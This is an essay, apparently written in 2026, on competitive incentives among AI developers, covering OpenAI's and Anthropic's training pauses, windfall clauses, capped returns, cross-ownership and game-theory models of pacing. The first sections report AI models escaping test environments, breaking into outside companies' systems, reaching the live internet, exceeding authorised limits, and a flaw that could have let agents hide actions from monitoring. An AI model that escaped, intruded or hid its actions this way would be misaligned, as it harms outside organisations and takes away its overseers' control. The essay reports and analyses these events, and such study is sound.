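OpenAI's August pause in AI training followed a July incident in which its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued. OpenAI's products also stayed available to customers, so the pause delayed research without cutting off revenue.

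The lasting cost may be larger. OpenAI now runs software that checks a model's internal activity at every step and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Constantin reports that the checks increase the computing power a job needs by about 20 percent, and that OpenAI requires them for reinforcement learning on all its most capable models. On the same chips, a training run that used to take 50 days would take 60. OpenAI wrote in August that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

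The monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Competition may have contributed to that mistake, because a company in a hurry has less time to check its assumptions and more reason to save a sixth of its chips. But people also underestimate new technology when they aren't racing, and Pachocki doesn't mention rivals in his account.

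OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents look for other ways out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the faults the agents had found and restarted training on October 1. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, the company has also moved this work into offline environments.

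The two pauses lasted a total of about 25 days, half the seven weeks that a lead on Epoch AI's index typically lasts. In Gan's model, a delay of that length would lower a company's chance of beating two level rivals from 33 to 32 percent. If winning were worth an extra $3 trillion, the lower chance would cost the company about $40 billion in expected value. The real cost was probably lower, because some training continued in August and the engineers used the time for fixes they would have had to make anyway.

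A company that cared only about finishing first would have tried to avoid these pauses, so competition can't fully explain how OpenAI behaves. A judgement that continuing was too risky fits the facts well. OpenAI's models had escaped twice, and it had good reason to expect more escapes if it kept training them the same way. It also had strong legal and reputational reasons to pause. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of those organisations might sue or stop buying its products.

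OpenAI had suffered what would count as a private setback in the laboratory game. The break-ins harmed outsiders, but much of the harm also fell on the company, and it had time to respond. We can therefore learn little from its pauses about how it would treat a danger that had not yet caused an embarrassing accident, or one that harmed only others.

Competition may have affected how soon OpenAI resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its working safeguards. On October 22, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood said they had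 not verified the fixes. A company under less pressure might have waited for that verification. But idle chips are expensive even without a rival, and OpenAI may have trusted its own tests.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint, because it kept a new product from customers. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's November 18 post gives Astra as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5, so OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to respond quickly. The theoretical models in which a laggard cuts corners to catch up would have predicted a release.

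However, customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. A bank that asks an agent to prepare a payment would be angry if the agent sent the money. So OpenAI might have withheld the model to protect its sales, even if it cared nothing for public safety. A model that was dangerous to the public but obedient to customers would be a harder test of whether OpenAI puts safety ahead of sales. OpenAI also gave up only part of a year's sales from one model, since it released another flagship in November.

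Anthropic's pause is harder to assess because how much it set the company back isn't public. On July 30, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests it had set up incorrectly. A month later, it said it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. As at OpenAI, the decision followed an accident, and caution, fear of lawsuits or concern for its reputation could each explain it. The February change to its policy didn't prevent the pause, so Anthropic is still willing to stop some work without a significant lead. But it stopped only part of its training, and it released Opus 5.5 in September.

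## Sharing the prize and limiting the pace

OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026 only after their models had broken into other systems or escaped from their own. To slow companies down before an accident, someone would have to reduce what they gain by coming first, or limit how fast all of them can develop AI.

### When several prizes work better than one

An employer with a fixed sum to award can offer it all as one prize or divide it. In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (2001), Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela worked out which option gets more work out of contestants. In their model, whoever does the most work wins, everyone bears the burden of their own work whether or not they win, and contestants know their own ability but not each other's. A single prize produces the most total work if each unit of work is as hard for a contestant as the one before. Several prizes can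 produce more if each unit is harder than the last.

Suppose three people compete for $1 million, and each person's cost per unit of work is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 cents and $1. Moldovanu and Sela's formulas then give:

| Cost of a unit of work | Work done for one prize of $1 million | Work done for two prizes of $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents (the ablest) | 1.55 million units | 0.61 million units |
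| 75 cents | 0.30 million units | 0.42 million units |
| 90 cents | 0.04 million units | 0.19 million units |
| Average contestant | 0.45 million units | 0.39 million units |

The second prize gives weaker contestants a fair chance of winning something, so they work harder. The strongest contestant eases off because second place now earns the same prize as first. Total work falls by 15 percent. If the burden of work instead rises with the square of the amount done, two prizes produce about 4 percent more work than one, although the strongest contestant still does less.

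The employer Moldovanu and Sela describe wants as much work as possible, whereas people who fear a dangerous race want the leader to do less. A second prize reduces the leader's effort in both versions of the example. It also encourages companies that are behind to work harder, which does little harm only if those companies add little danger.

### Promising to give the winnings away

Nobody awards the prize in AI, so companies or governments would have to arrange any sharing themselves. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Under one illustrative schedule, a company would give away none of its annual profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of the portion between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of the portion between 1 and 10 percent, and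 half of anything above that.

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. Under the clause, a company with annual profits of $1.2 trillion would therefore give away about $11 billion, or less than 1 percent of its profits. With profits of $12 trillion, it would give away about $2.2 trillion, or 18 percent. Because the clause takes so little from ordinary profits, companies give up little by signing it, but it also does little to slow a race for those profits.

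Under Tullock's formula, spending is proportional to the gap between what the winner and loser receive, so if every company expected to give away 18 percent of the prize, each would spend 18 percent less trying to win it. The effect would be about twice as large if the money went to the losing developer, but the public would then get nothing from the clause. With two companies and profits of $12 trillion, the winner would keep $9.8 trillion and the loser would get $2.2 trillion, which narrows the gap by 36 percent.

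*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* found that companies gain from signing a windfall clause in many cases, particularly when the race is more dangerous. Enforcing the clause is harder than giving companies a reason to sign it, because a company that earned a tenth of the world's output could afford a very long lawsuit, or could spend the money on chips and report no profit. Anthropic reported an operating loss in a quarter when it had $17 billion in revenue.

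OpenAI once had a stricter limit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm whose first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and it said it expected lower limits for later investors. Anything above the caps belonged to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. An investor who put in $10 million could still receive up to $1 billion, so the cap reduced the reward only for successes that would have paid more than that.

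Capping returns at 100 times the investment did reduce the reward for gambling. Suppose an investor must choose between a certain return of 100 times the investment and a coin flip between 50 times and 1,000 times. The coin flip returns an average of 525 times the investment without the cap but only 75 times with it, so the cap makes the certain return the better choice.

The cap also made it harder to raise money, since investors pay less for shares with capped returns. SoftBank made part of a planned $40 billion investment conditional on a reorganisation, and in October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

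This change gave the nonprofit a larger share of an ordinary success and a much smaller share of an extraordinary one. Suppose the caps would have limited everyone else to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI became worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old arrangement, but its 26 percent would now be worth $260 billion. At $10 trillion, it would have received $9 trillion before but would have $2.6 trillion now, not counting its right to extra shares. OpenAI removed the limit on private gains just as investors were starting to take gains of that size seriously. A windfall clause could fail in the same way if signatories can renegotiate it before the money arrives.

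### Helping a rival finish first

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The charter suggests that OpenAI might do this when the rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The promise could make the leader more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader gives up safety because the runner-up might overtake it, and it loses that reason if the runner-up has agreed to help. But OpenAI would have to give up its chance of winning, and the charter doesn't entitle it to anything in return. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival meets the conditions. Anthropic caught up with OpenAI in 2026, and the two have kept competing.

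A company that wants profits would be more likely to keep such a promise if the winner had to pay it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when two teams don't know anyone's capability and μ = 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent if the winner keeps everything. It falls to 33 percent if the winner has to give the loser a fifth of the prize. If the loser gets a third, both teams choose complete safety. Real companies would respond less neatly, but the example shows that an unequal split can provide most of the benefit.

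### Owning part of a rival

Owning shares in a rival also lets a company profit if that rival wins. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, or at least 9 percent of the company. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Anthropic also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to a group that included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

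Suppose Google and Anthropic compete under Tullock's formula for a prize worth $900 billion, and Google owns 10 percent of Anthropic. Without the stake, each would spend $225 billion. With it, Google still gets $90 billion if Anthropic wins, so it cuts its spending to about $202 billion. Anthropic, which owns none of Google, spends about $224 billion, so total spending falls by about 5 percent.

Google also can't use its shares to make Anthropic slow down. Mowshowitz notes that Google and Amazon receive Class N shares, which carry no votes. If Google expects OpenAI to be the main competitor, its stake could even speed up the race by giving Google a reason to supply Anthropic with more chips.

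Mutual ownership would slow the race more. If two companies each owned 20 percent of the other, the winner's own investors would keep 80 percent of the prize and the loser's would get 20 percent. The gap between winning and losing would shrink by 40 percent, and so would spending. But each company would also profit when the other raised its prices, so competition might weaken and leave customers paying more, and competition authorities would have good reason to object.

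### Paying staff to be patient

Companies could also reduce their employees' incentive to rush, since a delay can cost anyone with equity a lot of money. For example, they could make employees wait longer for their money, so that they care whether a model is still causing problems years later.

The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's founders and anyone with more than 0.5 percent of the company may have to wait up to a year after the listing to sell their remaining shares, while most other holders wait up to 180 days. Companies use such restrictions to keep a flood of shares from pushing down the price. Most of the harm a model might do would take longer than a year to appear.

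Since 2015, British regulators have required banks to be able to reclaim senior staff's bonuses for at least seven years. Suppose an AI company adopts the same rule, pays a manager a $5 million bonus, and can take it all back if a model causes a serious accident within that time. If releasing the model a month early raises the chance of such an accident by 10 percentage points, the early release costs the manager $500,000 on average. This deters managers from risking accidents that the company would survive and could trace to a decision, but not a catastrophe that would leave nobody to reclaim the money.

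An employer that adds such conditions has to pay more, because a rival can offer the same pay without them. Companies could avoid this by agreeing on common terms, but American law treats agreements that hold down pay as a serious offence. The Justice Department sued Apple, Google and several other companies in 2010 over promises not to approach one another's staff, and four of those companies later paid workers $415 million.

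Bonuses for safety results have a different weakness. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying people for the easily measured part of a job draws their effort away from the rest. If researchers earn $10,000 for each fault they find, they will look for common, minor faults. If managers lose their bonus whenever someone reports an incident, they will discourage reports.

Anthropic has also given its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect four of its seven directors. The trust's share in the company gives it no part of the profits, so a trustee loses nothing personally if a model comes out late. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. Employees who pledge shares to charity also receive extra votes on special matters. Someone who has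 pledged 80 percent of their shares has less to gain personally from a high share price, but may still want one for the sake of the charity.

### When each company can see the other stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why agreement is so hard.

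In their model, two companies improve their technology at the same steady speed until each stops for good. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either company is still developing, a disaster can happen that ends both companies' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they go on selling what they have.

One of their numerical examples shows how far apart private and joint decisions can be, if we measure time in years. When both companies advance together, their profits grow by 30 percent a year. A company that advances alone also takes customers from its rival, so its profits grow by 80 percent a year. The hazard starts at 20 percent a year and rises by about half each year. If the companies decided together, they would stop once the hazard reached 30 percent. Deciding separately, each compares the hazard with the 80 percent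 it could gain by pulling ahead:

| | When they stop | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Companies decide together | After 1.0 years | 22% |
| Companies compete and see each other stop at once | After 3.5 years | 78% |

Perfect visibility eventually leads the competing companies to stop, but on these numbers only after a long and very dangerous race. After 3.5 years, a company whose rival has stopped would rather stop too than take the lead. Each company therefore knows that the other will stop if it does, so neither has a reason to continue.

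This result depends on the danger ending when development ends. If existing models remain dangerous, stopping protects a company only from further increases in risk, and the example no longer has a definite stopping point. A company already facing severe danger has less future profit to protect, so it is more willing to continue.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company learns of its rival's stop only after a delay. Until the rival finds out, the company that stopped first falls behind and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster. In another of their examples, the hazard is 100 percent a year, which means about a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. The average delay would then have to exceed 15 years for neither company to stop. With a hazard of 60 percent, it would have to exceed seven years. If the delay is shorter, the companies eventually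 stop, though each may hold out for a while in the hope that the other stops first.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each company in the example with the 100 percent hazard thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. The result then depends on how long news of a stop takes to arrive:

| Average delay | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 28 months | Both may stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
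| 7 to 28 months | Both race until disaster |
| Less than 7 months | Stopping first can pay, so an endless race becomes less likely |

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can therefore make matters worse. When the news takes three years, a company loses a lot by waiting for proof, so it may as well stop on the agreed day. When the news takes one year, a company loses less by waiting, and if both companies wait for proof, neither stops. Stopping first and relying on the other to follow becomes worthwhile only when the news arrives within about seven months.

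More trust helps a great deal. If each company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, and news takes two years to arrive, two willing companies have at most about a 4 percent chance of racing forever. But companies need more trust when the technology is less dangerous, because an endless race then harms them less. With a two-year delay, they always race to disaster if trust is below about 9 percent when the hazard is 100 percent, or below about 38 percent when it is 60 percent.

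### Slowing down without stopping

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for the fact that AI companies can slow down and speed up again. It assumes that knowledge of how to make AI safe improves at a steady rate, and that systems are dangerous only to the extent that their capabilities have outrun that knowledge. Companies "pace" when they advance capabilities only as fast as safety knowledge improves.

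Suppose a company at full speed raises its own profits by 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 25 percent, and safety advances half as fast as capabilities could. Racing then adds half a year's worth of extra capability each year compared with pacing. If both companies race, each one's profits grow an extra 12.5 percent a year, since most of what each gains it loses to the other's progress. If only one races, its profits grow an extra 25 percent. In the simplest case, where the hazard is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, these figures separate three regions:

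| Hazard when capabilities are ahead of safety | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 12.5% a year | Racing |
| 12.5% to 25% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 25% a year | Pacing |

When the hazard is low, both companies earn more by racing and accepting the danger. When it is high, a company would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. In between, both would be better off if they both slowed down, but neither wants to slow down while the other races. Each can slow down as long as the other does and threaten to race forever if the other starts racing.

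Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety advances 80 percent as fast as capabilities could, the boundaries fall from 12.5 and 25 percent to 5 and 10 percent. Gan, by contrast, finds that companies race harder when safety research becomes more productive. The results differ because pacing here removes the danger entirely, so better safety research lets a company earn more without taking any risk.

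Even a high hazard doesn't guarantee restraint if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, because a leader may lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it keeps racing. A leader that does slow down must also let its rival draw level, because the rival has no reason to slow down until then.

Secret progress can undo an agreement in the middle region. If a company can keep a new model private before releasing it, it can race unnoticed during that delay and build a lead that its rival's later response won't erase. With the profit figures above and future profits discounted at 30 percent a year, pacing survives a delay of up to 4.5 years if the hazard is 20 percent, but only 14 months if it is 15 percent and less than three months if it is 13 percent. Companies near the lower boundary need to see one another's internal models almost at once.

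Nobody knows which region AI is in. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months corresponds to a hazard of about 92 percent a year, far into the region where companies would pace. A 10 percent chance spread over ten years corresponds to about 1 percent a year, and companies would race at that level. The model has only two companies, which care only about their own profits. Companies that cared about harm to other people would find it easier to pace.

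### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the statement urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Such tools would address slow detection, since companies can't respond to a rival's speed unless they can measure it. The statement might also increase trust by showing that people inside frontier companies want to slow down. The signatories don't set the pace, but they could pressure managers by threatening to leave for a rival.

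In a September essay, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access to its models as its own employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei also called for American regulation and, until it arrives, voluntary cooperation among developers under a legal waiver from the government.

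Embedded evaluators could remove most of the lag between a company's private progress and what its rivals know. But they would have to report how fast the company's models are improving, not just whether it follows its safety rules. An evaluator could truthfully confirm that a company has good security while its research speed doubles. Evaluators would also need permission to share what they learn about progress with rivals or a neutral body, and companies have strong reasons to keep it secret.

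Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to mean that the company won't be the first to slow down. The filing's wording is milder, as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic warns that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of rivals that take fewer, so it already accepts some delay. But Mowshowitz's stronger reading agrees with what Anthropic's executives have said elsewhere.

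TechCentral.ie also reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic stopped releasing models for six months while its rivals continued, all its models would be at least six months old by the end, and models that old now bring in less than a fifth of its revenue. Many customers would surely keep using Anthropic's latest models for a while, but the figure helps explain why the company won't stop alone.

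Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it first promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and $380 billion when it dropped the promise in February 2026. It doesn't claim that the rise in value caused the reversal. But if a pause would cost Anthropic 1 percent of its value, that cost rose from $40 million to $3.8 billion. Companies might keep such promises more often if they made them binding while the prize was still small.

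Pacing is still possible given Anthropic's position. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, two companies that would each slow down only if the other did can still slow down together. They need a common starting date, a way to check each other's compliance, and enough trust that neither waits for the other to move first. Amodei recognises this in his call for industry coordination, but the call doesn't include a date or a measurable limit.

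The White House accord neither shares the prize nor limits the pace, and Gan expects it to slow the race very little. Its outside auditors check each company's internal controls, but the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to know how fast the others are moving. No Chinese developer signed the accord. It could become more useful if the same auditors later checked whether companies kept their research computing power within an agreed limit, since they would already have access.

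Companies have shown little sign of limiting their pace since then. The leading developers kept releasing flagship models in November, and Anthropic then raised about $107 billion, which it can spend on more computing power. A binding rule now depends mainly on Congress. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that some investors fear a regulatory crackdown in 2027, when Democrats will lead Congress. This suggests they expect a law to cost the companies more than the voluntary promises have.

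### Objections to a common limit

An agreement among competitors to slow down looks like a cartel. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled by agreeing not to restrain research on it. AI companies that agreed to delay research would face a similar charge, even if they did it for safety. This is why Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver. A narrow waiver could allow limits on training new frontier models while still forbidding companies to discuss prices, wages or the supply of existing models.

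*Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz warn that government intervention would mainly protect established companies. Whether it would depends largely on the rule. If the government issued ten licences to train large models, the companies that got them could become very profitable. If it limited only the most capable models, laggards could keep working until they caught up, and the leaders would lose the most. Rules that require expensive audits fall between the two, because a $50 million audit is trivial for Google but could ruin a start-up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that having fewer companies in the race can be safer, which gives governments some reason to accept concentration, though customers would then need protection from high prices.

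Foreign rivals limit how long one country can slow down alone. If American companies stopped and the developers of open models, many of them Chinese, continued at the same speed, the American lead would last about four months. It might last longer, because followers learn partly from the leaders' models and would have less to copy. But a longer pause would need Chinese participation or some way to slow Chinese companies. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their models may also apply to the United States and China, where detection is likely to be much slower and distrust much greater than between two companies in San Francisco.

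Delay also harms people who would have benefited from better AI. Anthropic lists faster drug discovery among the benefits it expects, according to The Business Times. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI could prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 600,000 more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of human extinction by even a hundredth of a percentage point, which would save about 800,000 lives on average. But if the worst plausible accident would kill 10 million people, the delay would have to lower its probability by 6 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. A limit that applied only to training more capable models would do less harm, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models.
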